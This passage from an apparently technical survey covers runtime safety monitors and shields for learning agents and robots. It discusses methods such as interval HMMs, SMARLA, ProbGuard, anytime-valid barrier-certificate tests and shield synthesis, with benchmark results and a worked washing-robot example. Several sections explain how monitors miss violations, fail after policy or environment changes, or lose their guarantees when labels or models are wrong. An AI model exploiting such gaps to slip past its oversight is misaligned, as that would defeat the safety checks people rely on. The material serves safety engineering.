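The proof requires the true probability to stay inside the interval, but this rule does not ensure that it does. If the first batch had contained 10,000 visits, the interval would be only 0.001 wide, while the observed frequency would typically be off by about 0.004. Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true values as the data grow without limit, but this does not show that the intervals contain those values when the data are finite. However, the intervals do stay wide for states that the system rarely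 visits, where an ordinary HMM is most likely to be badly wrong.

In experiments on a benchmark where one robot watches another to avoid a collision, an ordinary HMM learned from data underestimated the risk on almost half of the test traces, though usually only slightly. The interval HMM almost always overestimated it. On another benchmark, which has regions that runs rarely reach, the ordinary HMM assigned a low risk to some traces whose true risk was high. Two monitors that learn directly from observations, one using regression and the other conformal prediction, were less accurate than the interval HMM.

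The interval monitor failed most clearly when Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the system's variables from the learner. On a snakes-and-ladders game with this coarser set of states, it underestimated the risk on a significant number of traces, though on fewer than the ordinary HMM did. No choice of intervals can make up for a missing variable, because without it the true system is not in the monitor's set of models. Large state spaces were also a problem. On an aircraft benchmark with 10,760 states, every monitor's estimates were far from the ideal, and a benchmark with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours.

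### SMARLA: learning from labelled episodes

Unlike an interval HMM, SMARLA (Zolfagharian et al., 2023) does not require a designer to list the system's states and possible transitions. It learns from episodes that testers have marked as safe or unsafe, and its only input is the agent's Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each action.

SMARLA first groups similar states into abstract states. It divides each Q-value by a chosen width d and rounds up. Two states belong to the same abstract state if the results match for every action. This reduced 424,962 states to 1,659 in one task and 115,730 to 136 in another. SMARLA then represents an episode as a list of ones and zeros recording which abstract states have occurred so far. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses this list to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a violation.

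Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on three standard tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and a violation occurs if the cart strays too far from the centre. In Mountain-Car, the agent must not drive over the left edge of a valley, and in Highway Driving it must not hit another vehicle. Each test consisted of 1,000 new episodes.

| Task | Training episodes | Of which unsafe | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left at the alarm |
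|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 2,200 | 215 | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 |
| Mountain-Car | 2,200 | 279 | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 |
| Highway Driving | 4,000 | 222 | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 |

SMARLA's results on the first two tasks are excellent, but on the highway it missed a third of the collisions and raised more false alarms than correct ones. The average warning came three steps before the collision, and the shortest came one step before. Counting how often each abstract state had occurred made predictions more accurate late in an episode, but increased the number of false alarms to 67.

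SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval passes 50 per cent. The interval is the average prediction plus or minus 1.96σ/√m, where σ is the spread of the trees' predictions and m is the number of trees. It measures only how much the trees disagree, although Zolfagharian and colleagues interpret it as a range for the actual probability of a violation. More trees would narrow the interval without providing any new information about the agent.

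SMARLA's features also leave out the order of events. If the washing robot's policy reads only the current room, its Q-values are the same whether the robot is clean or dirty. The safe run W C S C L and the unsafe run S C W C L then contain the same abstract states the same number of times, so SMARLA assigns both the same risk. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using sequences of abstract states in future work. Their three tasks did not test this limitation, because each violation was a single event such as a collision.

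### ProbGuard: a Markov chain learned from runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) keeps some information about the order of states by learning how the system moves from one to the next. It uses true-or-false facts that matter for the rule, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and treats each combination of values as a symbolic state. It then counts the transitions between these states in recorded runs to build a Markov chain. In one household example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the chain gives this transition a probability of 31/184, or about 17 per cent.

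A model checker uses the chain to compute the probability that the run will stay safe from each symbolic state. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes it stricter. For rules with deadlines, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues combine the chain with a countdown automaton like the one for the underwater vehicle, and compute the probability from the product state. The calculation is the same as the one that gave 0.35 for the dirty robot in the corridor.

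ProbGuard's driving tests ran in simulation on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. ProbGuard learned each chain from 30 runs of one scenario. In all seven test scenarios that ended in a violation, it gave a warning beforehand. The tests then measured false alarms on safe drives from six scenarios.

| Threshold θ | Shortest warning | Longest warning | False-positive rate |
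|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

ProbGuard gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, at a threshold where it also had a false-positive rate of 100 per cent. The results for θ = 0.3 are more useful. Three of the seven warnings at that threshold came less than a second before the violation. One came 0.01 seconds before, less than the 0.1 seconds ProbGuard takes to compute a risk. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also used the safe drives to choose the threshold, so the false-positive rate of 0 per cent may not hold on new safe drives.

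Wang, Poskitt and colleagues compare ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that predicts robustness values. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than the strictest version of REDriver in two scenarios, later in three, and at the same time in the other two. They do not give REDriver's false-positive rate, so the comparison does not show which monitor is better.

The household tests used a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. For these tasks, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report the outcomes of ProbGuard's interventions, but not how many of its alarms were correct. Without ProbGuard, 40.6 per cent of tasks ended in unsafe behaviour and 59.4 per cent succeeded. When ProbGuard stopped the robot at θ = 0.9, these figures fell to 2.6 and 10.4 per cent. The monitor prevented unsafe behaviour in about 38 tasks out of 100, but also stopped about 49 that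 would otherwise have succeeded. When it warned the model instead of stopping it, 14.1 per cent of tasks ended in unsafe behaviour and 47.7 per cent succeeded.

Thirty runs are few for learning a chain. An event that occurs in 5 per cent of runs has a 21 per cent chance of not appearing in any of the 30, and in the driving tests the chain would then give it a probability of zero. In the household tests, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues avoided such zeros by adding 1 to the count of every transition that makes sense, but this distorts the estimates for rare states. If a state occurred twice and has four possible successors, each successor that never followed it gets a probability of 1/6. They calculate that guaranteeing an estimated probability within 0.1 of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving. A stronger guarantee for the household tasks would take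 between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

Even unlimited runs would not correct a poor choice of facts. One rule that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues discuss lets the agent leave the kitchen for at most 10 minutes if the stove is on. The chain for this rule records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. An agent that has been away for one minute is in the same symbolic state as one that has been away for nine, so ProbGuard gives both the same risk. Adding the countdown automaton from the driving tests would solve this.

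### When the policy or the environment changes

Every estimate in this section depends on probabilities that an engineer supplied or a program learned from earlier runs. If the policy or the environment changes, the monitor keeps using the old probabilities.

The dirty robot in the corridor had a risk of 0.35. If further training changes its policy so that it chooses the laboratory with probability 0.6 and the sink and the waste bay with probability 0.2 each, the risk becomes 0.54 / 0.74 = 0.73. The monitor would still report 0.35 and, at a threshold of 0.5, would raise no alarm. The building, the door and the rule are unchanged, and an automaton for the washing rule would work as well as before.

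Changes in the environment can make the monitor overestimate or underestimate risk. If the share of contaminated robots falls from 10 to 1 per cent, the true risk after two positive readings is 0.39, but the monitor reports 0.88 and raises a false alarm. If the share rises to 50 per cent, the true risk after one positive reading is 0.89, but the monitor reports 0.47 and raises no alarm.

Interventions can have the same effect. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues build the chain from runs collected before deployment and do not update it afterwards. Once ProbGuard starts adding warnings to the language model's instructions, the agent no longer behaves as it did in those runs. If the agent responds well to the warnings, the chain will overestimate the remaining risk.

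A cautious monitor is protected against small changes if the new probabilities stay inside its intervals. But the intervals narrow as the monitor learns from more runs, so after many runs of the old policy, a new policy's probabilities are more likely to fall outside them. Skurka and colleagues' method widens an interval when new data contradict it, but this helps only if someone keeps collecting runs in which the true states are known.

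A monitor can sometimes detect that its predictions may be unreliable, as when SMARLA encounters an abstract state that never occurred in training. Zolfagharian and colleagues say the system could then either stop the agent or ignore the new state and continue. They chose the second option because new states were rare in their tests and the predictions were usually still correct. However, those tests used the same agent and simulator as the training episodes, and new states would probably be more common, and more informative, if either changed. Checking for new states would not detect the dirty robot's new policy, because the robot still visits the same four rooms.

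Comparing predictions with outcomes is a more general check. If a monitor reports a risk of 0.35 on 20 occasions, about 7 should end in a violation. With the new policy, about 15 would, and an engineer would soon notice the difference. Errors are much harder to detect when violations are rare. Detecting a rise in risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 takes several thousand runs, and by then the agent will have caused several of the violations the monitor was meant to prevent.

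## How monitors are tested

To test a monitor, engineers run it on many episodes and compare its alarms with the violations that occurred. They use five main measures:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of violations that the monitor detects (the rest are missed alarms) |
| False-alarm rate | Share of safe cases in which the monitor raises an alarm |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are correct |
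| Lead time | Number of steps between an alarm and the violation |
| Running cost | Time and memory that the monitor needs at each step |

A "case" can be a single step or a whole episode, and this choice can change the result completely.

### Scoring steps or episodes

Suppose a tester runs 100 episodes of 200 steps each, and 10 of them end in a violation. The tester wants an alarm at each of the last 20 steps before every violation, or 200 steps in total. The monitor raises an alarm at all 20 steps in nine of the unsafe episodes and at none of them in the tenth. It also raises a one-step false alarm in 45 of the 90 safe episodes.

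| | Per step | Per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 180 of 200 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| False-alarm rate | 45 of 19,800 (0.2%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| Precision | 180 of 225 (80%) | 9 of 54 (17%) |

Scoring by steps counts a correct alarm that lasts 20 steps 20 times and a one-step false alarm once. Scores per episode would be more useful to an operator who has to respond whenever an alarm starts. The effect is milder for the insulin monitor of Zhou and colleagues, which had an F1 score of 0.97 per step and 0.83 per simulation in the first simulator.

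Scoring by episode can also make a monitor look better than it is. A monitor that raises its alarm only at the last step before each violation has a detection rate of 100 per cent when scored by episode but 5 per cent when scored by step. Testers who score by episode therefore need to report lead time as well.

Average lead time can mislead because it leaves out the violations the monitor missed. Suppose one violation allows 2 steps of warning and another allows 40. A monitor that detects both has an average lead time of 21 steps, while a monitor that detects only the second averages 40. Lead time also means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that always raises an alarm at the first step has the longest lead times. ProbGuard's longest warning, for instance, came at a setting where it raised an alarm on every safe drive.

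In practice, how often the warning is long enough for the response matters more than the average warning length. If a robot needs five steps to stop, a four-step warning is too late, even if the average is longer. The monitor's computing time also uses up some of the warning.

### When violations are rare

Suppose 1 per cent of episodes are unsafe, and that a monitor detects 95 per cent of them and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe episodes. Of 10,000 episodes, 100 are unsafe and the monitor detects 95. The other 9,900 are safe, and it raises a false alarm in 495 of them. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are correct.

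The same monitor has a very different precision when violations are more or less common:

| Unsafe episodes | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If 1 per cent of episodes are unsafe, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of just under 1 per cent for half of its alarms to be correct.

Testers often inject faults to produce enough violations to study, which can make precision, the share of alarms that are correct, far higher in testing than in use. More than a third of the insulin simulations led to a hazard, and the monitor's false-alarm rate per simulation was 12 per cent in one simulator. If only 1 per cent of real 12-hour periods were hazardous, at most 8 per cent of its alarms would be correct at that false-alarm rate. Detection and false-alarm rates change less between testing and use, as long as the unsafe episodes in the test resemble the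 real ones.

Low precision can still be acceptable if an alarm causes little disruption and a violation causes a lot of harm. But people may start to ignore a monitor if five out of six of its alarms are false.

Unless testers inject faults, they may see too few violations to measure the detection rate precisely. If a monitor detects all 20 violations in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval).

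### Checking at every step

A monitor that checks at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the probability of one is 0.1 per cent at each step and errors are independent, the probability of at least one in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. In practice errors tend to cluster, which lowers this figure. The problem affects monitors that rely on uncertain evidence, but not an automaton that reads correct labels, because it raises an alarm only when the rule is broken.

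One remedy is to divide the acceptable risk of a false alarm among the steps. For a 5 per cent risk over 1,000 steps, each step may contribute 0.005 per cent. But the engineer has to know the episode's length in advance, and such a strict limit makes real problems harder to detect.

Anytime-valid tests avoid this by accumulating evidence as if they were placing bets. Take the washing robot's laboratory door, which sticks one time in ten, and suppose that an engineer wants to know if it has got worse. The evidence starts at 1. Each time the door sticks, the monitor multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and each time it opens, by 0.8. If the door still sticks one time in ten, the average factor is

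0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the evidence does not grow on average. The monitor raises an alarm if the evidence reaches 20. The chance of this ever happening to an unchanged door is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who started with 1 and stopped on reaching 20 would make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This result is Ville's inequality, and it holds however many times the robot tries the door.

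If the door now sticks three times in ten, the evidence typically grows by about 16 per cent per attempt and reaches 20 after roughly 20 attempts. An ordinary significance test gives no such protection, because repeating a 5 per cent test after every attempt would almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

### Testing a learned safety certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to a safety proof that may no longer hold. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a nonnegative number to every state. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from any safe state, its expected value at the next step is no higher than its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from a starting state x₀ is then at most B(x₀).

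When a neural network learns B from data, the condition on the expected value may be false in some states. It may also become false when the environment changes. The monitor tests it by updating the evidence M at each step:

M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 + λ(t) × [B(x(t+1)) − B(x(t))])

λ(t) is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets using earlier changes in B. The bet is larger when B has recently been rising and zero when B has been falling. It is capped at 1/B(x(t)) so that the evidence cannot become negative. If the certificate is valid, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α during an episode is at most α.

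This limit applies to each episode separately. With α = 0.05, a valid certificate could produce up to five false alarms on average in 100 episodes. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 100 below 5 per cent, the engineer can divide α by 100, but this raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 2,000 and makes detection slower.

Cao and colleagues first tested the monitor on small simulated systems, with 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. With α = 0.05 and valid certificates, no starting state had an alarm rate above 0.9 per cent. With invalid certificates, about 80 per cent of starting states had an alarm rate above 5 per cent.

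An alarm means that the certificate is probably wrong, not that harm is coming. In one system, an added disturbance made the certificate invalid, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of a million runs. None of those runs left the safe region, so all the alarms would count as false if they were scored as predictions of harm, even though they were correct about the certificate.

The monitor still helped prevent harm in a test on a simulated robot arm. The arm's policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements). Cao and colleagues injected faults such as turning the arm's commands in the wrong direction or pushing its hand with a constant force. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With the monitor's alarm set to lock its brakes, the arm left the workspace in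 19 runs. It completed its task in 10 runs with the brakes and 12 without them. In several of the 19 runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence.

For this test, the researchers lowered the alarm threshold early in each episode to get faster warnings. Their formula then guarantees only that the chance of a false alarm in an episode is at most about 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a constant threshold. With the lowered threshold, 19 runs left the workspace, compared with 40 with the constant one. Evaluating B and updating the evidence took 0.43 milliseconds per step, less than 1 per cent of the time between commands on an arm that receives 20 a second.

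### ManiGuard: testing policies with monitors

A tester can also use a monitor to measure how safe a policy is. Peng and colleagues do this with ManiGuard, a set of 200 simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Each task has four variants, which change the colour of an object, the wording of the instruction, the positions of the objects or the room. Automata check the safety rules at every step, using labels that a program computes from the simulator's physics. The automata never stop the robot, so a run can break a rule and still complete its task.

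Peng and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models in more than 23,000 runs. The models were π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, and the smaller SmolVLA. They tested all but GR00T as released, then all four after fine-tuning on demonstrations of the tasks. A motion planner generated the demonstrations, and the monitor discarded any that broke a rule, which left 8,000, or 40 per task.

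The table shows the results on the original tasks, with 600 runs per row:

| Policy | Touched a task object | Broke a rule, all runs | Broke a rule, runs with contact | Completed the task safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 as released | 41.3% | 22.3% | 54.0% | 0.3% |
| π0 as released | 56.3% | 16.7% | 29.6% | 0.2% |
| SmolVLA as released | 33.0% | 16.8% | 51.2% | 0% |
| π0.5 fine-tuned | 83.7% | 17.5% | 20.9% | 29.8% |
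| π0 fine-tuned | 95.8% | 23.8% | 24.8% | 27.0% |
| GR00T fine-tuned | 87.0% | 28.0% | 32.2% | 15.5% |
| SmolVLA fine-tuned | 88.7% | 37.3% | 42.1% | 7.5% |

The released models broke no safety rule in 78 to 83 per cent of all runs, but in many of those runs the arm never touched anything relevant. When it did, it broke a rule in 30 to 54 per cent of runs. The overall violation rate is the share of runs with contact multiplied by the violation rate in those runs. Fine-tuning lowered SmolVLA's violation rate in runs with contact but also made it touch objects far more often, so its overall violation rate more than doubled.

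Between 6 and 21 per cent of the fine-tuned policies' successful runs broke a safety rule, which a test of task success alone would have missed.

More demonstrations of the same kind did not clearly help. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to put objects in a cabinet with 8, 20, 32 and 40 demonstrations per task. Violation rates in runs with contact were 35, 32, 42 and 30 per cent, and the policy completed at most 4 per cent of runs safely. Since every demonstration was safe, they suggest the policy may also need examples of near-failures and recoveries.

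The time of the first violation affects how much a monitor could do to prevent it. The released models usually broke a rule almost as soon as they touched an object. In every group of tasks for which Peng and colleagues report a median, the median first violation came within the first 5 per cent of the time remaining after contact. A monitor that waited for contact before estimating the risk would have had very little lead time.

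### Few of the failures concern order

Only two of ManiGuard's six task groups have rules about order, and these rules also contain invariants. The last column shows violations by the four fine-tuned policies on the original tasks.

| Group | Tasks | Rule | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | 55 | Do not drop, topple or spill anything | 0 of 660 |
| Cabinet | 35 | Do not drop or topple anything near the drawer | 182 of 420 |
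| Stack | 28 | Do not drop or topple anything while unstacking | 171 of 336 |
| Dusty | 26 | Never touch or drop the food | 107 of 312 |
| Lid | 30 | Keep the container on the table until its lid is on, and never drop it | 39 of 360 |
| Jar | 26 | Keep the jar on the table until it is closed, and never drop or tip it | 141 of 312 |

At least 460 of the 640 violations, or 72 per cent, were therefore of plain invariants. The other 180 happened in the Lid and Jar tasks, where the published counts do not separate violations of order from dropping or tipping. So violations of order occurred in at most 28 per cent of the runs with a violation, and possibly far fewer. In the Dusty tasks, the robot has to clean a container before pouring food into it, but this order is part of the goal and the safety monitor doesn't check it.

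Stating the rules in the instruction had mixed effects. In the Jar tasks, adding the rules in plain English during both training and testing raised the share of contact runs without a violation by 11 to 13 percentage points for all three policies. In the Stack tasks, which have only invariants, adding the rules lowered this share for two of the three. But the tasks differ in other ways, including length, so the difference in results is not evidence that policies learn rules about order more easily.

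Even the ordering rules in ManiGuard hardly need memory. The current state shows whether the lid is on the container, so a single-state monitor could enforce "never lift the container without its lid". That rule would arguably be better than the actual one, which stops applying once the lid has been on, so a robot may put the lid on, knock it off and then lift the open container. ManiGuard is therefore strong evidence that robot policies break safety rules, but weak evidence about history-dependent hazards like the washing robot's.

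### Testing the monitor itself

The open container case shows a flaw in the rule that ManiGuard's scores cannot detect. The benchmark defines a violation as whatever the automaton flags, so by that definition the automaton never misses a violation or raises a false alarm. ManiGuard tests the policy on the assumption that the monitor is correct.

The labels can be wrong as well. In ManiGuard, a liquid counts as spilled only when more than 15 per cent of its particles have left the container, so a robot tipping 10 per cent of a cup of coffee over a laptop does not count as a spill.

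Peng and colleagues tested three fine-tuned policies on one Clutter scene and one simplified Cabinet scene, both in simulation and on a physical robot arm, where a human operator judged each run. In Clutter, there were no violations in 180 simulated runs, but the operator recorded 57 in 180 runs on the physical arm. Of these, 53 occurred after a change to an object's appearance or position. Across both scenes, success rates in simulation were strongly correlated with those on the physical arm (0.91), but violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09). The simulated physics, the labels or the operator's stricter judgement could each explain the difference, and the real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately.

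To find errors in the monitor, a tester needs a source of correct verdicts that does not depend on it. For an automaton, short traces with known verdicts are a good start. The washing monitor should raise an alarm on W C L and W C C C L but not on S C L or W C S C L. These traces test whether the automaton matches the engineer's intention, but not whether the intended rule prevents harm.

A monitor that estimates risk needs a different comparison, because even a perfect one cannot predict every outcome. Skurka and colleagues define an ideal monitor as the one with the smallest average squared error among all monitors that receive the same observations. In the earlier contamination example, the correct risk after one positive reading was 0.47, so with a threshold of 0.5 the ideal monitor raises no alarm. If the robot turns out to be contaminated, this counts as a missed alarm, but the sensor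 caused it. Comparing a monitor with the ideal one separates the monitor's own errors from those caused by its sensors. However, computing the ideal monitor requires an accurate model of the system, which testers usually have only in simulation.

Another option is to measure the harm directly. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, present a simulator add-on that calculates physical damage during 32 household tasks. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100. At each step, the program subtracts damage from force, heat, cold and liquids. For force, the damage is

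Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

where the load combines impacts with steady squeezing or pulling. A fragile object has a low threshold and a high Λ. Suppose that a cup has a threshold of 50 newtons and loses half a point for every newton above it. A grip of 60 newtons costs 5 points per step, which is minor for one step but destroys the cup after 20. Health is a running total, so this measure can capture harm that accumulates over many steps.

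A tester could run an automaton alongside this damage measure and compare the results. Damage without a violation suggests a missing rule or a faulty label. If the automaton reports a violation but there is no damage, that suggests the rule is too strict or the event was a near miss that the rule correctly forbade. The damage measure can also be wrong, since users set its thresholds and Balaji and colleagues call it an approximation. Only one of its two simulators supports damage from temperature and liquids.

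The measure also has to suit the hazard. If the unwashed robot enters the laboratory, nothing breaks, overheats or gets wet, so every object keeps a health of 100. An independent test of the washing monitor would need something like swabs from the laboratory's surfaces.

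## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

The washing monitor reports a violation only after the unwashed robot has entered the laboratory, which is too late to prevent contamination. A shield uses the monitor's memory to block or replace unsafe actions, sometimes several steps before the violation would occur.

Suppose the building also has a one-way passage (P) from the corridor to the laboratory. Once inside, the robot can only go forward. Entering the passage while contaminated does not break the rule, but it makes a violation certain. A shield that only checked whether the next step breaks the rule would block a contaminated robot at the laboratory door but still let it into the passage.

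### The product of environment and monitor

A map of the building shows that the passage leads to the laboratory, but not whether the robot is contaminated. The automaton for the washing rule records contamination but knows nothing about passages. To look ahead, a shield needs both, so engineers combine them into one model whose states are the product states (s, q). The environment's state s changes with the same probabilities as before, and the memory state q follows the automaton's table δ:

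P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

In this model, the washing rule is an invariant: never reach a product state whose memory is "violated".

Five rooms and three memory states give 15 pairs, of which 12 can occur. In five of them the rule is already broken. These are the other seven:

| Product state | Possible moves |
|---|---|
| (C, clean) | Waste bay: (W, contaminated). Sink: (S, clean). Laboratory door: (L, clean), or (C, clean) if it sticks. Passage: (P, clean) |
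| (C, contaminated) | Waste bay: (W, contaminated). Sink: (S, clean). Laboratory door: (L, violated), or (C, contaminated) if it sticks. Passage: (P, contaminated) |
| (P, clean) | Forward: (L, clean) |
| (P, contaminated) | Forward: (L, violated) |
| (W, contaminated) | Corridor: (C, contaminated) |
| (S, clean) | Corridor: (C, clean) |
| (L, clean) | Corridor: (C, clean) |

### The safety game

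The shield's designer treats the product as a game between the agent and the environment. The agent chooses an action, and the environment then chooses any outcome that the action can have, however unlikely. The agent wins if it never reaches a violated state. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm that works backwards from the violations to find every dangerous state, meaning one from which the environment can force a violation:

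1. Put every violated product state into a set D.
2. Add every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome in D.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The states outside D form the winning region. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in that region.

In the robot's building, D starts with the five violated states. The first round adds (P, contaminated), because the only move from there leads to (L, violated). It does not add (C, contaminated), because the robot can still go to the sink. The second round adds nothing, so the algorithm stops. In the corridor, the shield then works as follows:

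| | Waste bay | Sink | Laboratory door | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, clean) | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| (C, contaminated) | allow | allow | block | block |

The shield blocks the laboratory door even though the door might stick and keep the robot out. One bad outcome is enough.

In a building with a different layout, the shield may have to block the robot much earlier. If the only exit from the waste bay led into the passage, the first round would add (P, contaminated) and the second (W, contaminated). The shield would then have to keep a clean robot out of the waste bay, three steps before the violation, so the robot could never do its job there.

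A shield built this way guarantees safety but not progress. In the original building, it would allow a contaminated robot to go back and forth between the waste bay and the corridor forever without washing.

The shield also blocks no more than it must, given its model. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) notes that there is always a single most permissive shield, which allows every action that any correct shield would allow. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proves that its shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation, whatever the agent did next.

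The algorithm's running time is proportional to the size of the product, which can be enormous. Ten variables with ten values each give 10¹⁰ environment states. Designers therefore leave out of the model anything that does not affect safety, such as the robot's destination or the temperature. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool for building shields and computes the shield in advance from such a reduced model, so that only actions need to be checked while the agent runs. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best current methods handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

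### A tank that needs memory and look-ahead

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Each second, 1 to 2 litres enter if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre leaves whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds, so the monitor has to track when the valve last moved.

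Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the valve is closed. If the controller opens the valve, the level could rise to 97 litres after one second and 99 after two, which is still safe. But the valve has to stay open for a third second, and the level could then reach 101. The shield therefore blocks the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres, the highest level from which three seconds of maximum inflow still leave the tank below 100. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres if the valve closed for three seconds.

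The product for this example has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the policy makes its choice, and Alshiekh and colleagues describe both arrangements.

A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. In (C, contaminated), the list contains the waste bay and the sink. For the policy, this is equivalent to an environment without the unsafe actions. Könighofer and colleagues point out that several common learning algorithms, including PPO, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a preemptive shield easy to set up. It can be hard to set up with an algorithm that has no such version.

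A post-posed shield lets the policy choose an action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. This works with almost any policy, including a trained one that was never designed for a shield. The designer has to choose the replacement, which can be the safe action most similar to the policy's choice or, if the policy ranks its actions, the highest-ranked safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also offers a fixed fallback, such as braking or doing nothing. A fixed fallback is simple but has to be safe whenever the shield uses it. Doing nothing, for example, breaks the rule when the underwater vehicle has one step left to surface.

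When a shield corrects an action during training, the learning algorithm also needs a reward for the action the agent originally chose. Suppose the contaminated robot chooses the laboratory door and the shield sends it to the sink instead. The algorithm can credit the resulting reward to the sink trip, which the robot actually made, and Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options for the door. If the algorithm records a penalty, the policy learns to avoid the door without ever contaminating the laboratory, although it may not learn this reliably. If the algorithm records the same reward as for the sink, nothing trains the policy to stop choosing the door, because the shield sends the robot to the sink either way. The shield must stay in place after training with both options, and removing it could be disastrous with the second.

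Könighofer and colleagues warn that a post-posed shield, if used carelessly, can slow learning by restricting exploration, and they recommend assigning the reward to the executed action. Learning algorithms that converge without a shield still converge with one if its corrections do not change over time. The convergence proof by Alshiekh and colleagues also assumes that the policy has access to the shield's state when the rule requires memory.

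### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four small simulated settings in 2017.

| Setting | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | Do not hit walls or another robot; on one map, do not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | No violations with a shield, and usually faster learning |
| Car driving round a block | Do not hit a wall | No crashes with a shield; the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training |
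| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface without a diver while oxygen is plentiful | No violations with a shield, and about the same score |
| Water tank | Do not overflow, run dry or move the valve too often | The shielded agents reached the best policy sooner |

Each shield with a reported computation time took two seconds or less to compute. On the grid with the second robot, only one version found the best route. In that version, the policy ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty for unsafe ones. With penalties, or with only one action proposed at a time, the robot learned a worse route. Shielding made learning faster in several tests, but what the policy learned depended on how the shielding was set up.

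Only the bomb and valve rules depend on history. For the other rules, the shield needed only information from the current state, such as the submarine's oxygen level. The grid shields also used exact maps, and the Seaquest shield took its inputs directly from the game's simulator, while the policy received only the screen image. The experiments therefore show that shields work when the model and labels are correct, but do not test the effect of errors in either.

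### What the guarantee assumes

A shield's guarantee depends on its model of the environment. The model can be coarse and does not need probabilities or rewards, but it must include everything that can happen in the real environment. If the map omits a second passage to the laboratory, the shield will let a contaminated robot take that passage.

A small error in the model can also have large consequences. Suppose the model assumes that a robot heading for the sink always arrives, but one day the sink's door sticks. The proof for Alshiekh and colleagues' shield covers only environments that fit the model, so the shield counts as having won the game as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. From then on, every action counts as safe, including entering the laboratory unwashed. Such a shield therefore needs a separate response to unexpected observations, such as stopping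 the robot.

A more cautious model prevents such surprises but makes the shield block more actions. If the model includes the possibility that any door opens into the laboratory, a contaminated robot can never leave the waste bay. The safety game does not use probabilities, so a failure that happens once in a million attempts counts the same as one that happens half the time. Shields with probabilistic guarantees are less strict because they take the likelihood of failure into account.

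The labels must also be correct, because a false report of a wash makes the shield allow both routes to the laboratory. Finally, the agent must start in the winning region, because outside it the environment can always force a violation.

### When no safe action exists

In the earlier example of conflicting rules, the underwater vehicle had to surface within 3 steps of picking up a diver and also stay down for at least 5 steps. If the vehicle decides when to pick up divers, a shield exists, but it has to block every pickup. If divers can climb aboard whenever they like, no shield can rule out a violation.

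A rule is realizable if the agent can always choose actions that obey it, whatever the environment does. For a finite model, one can check this by solving the safety game, because the rule is realizable exactly when the starting state is outside D.

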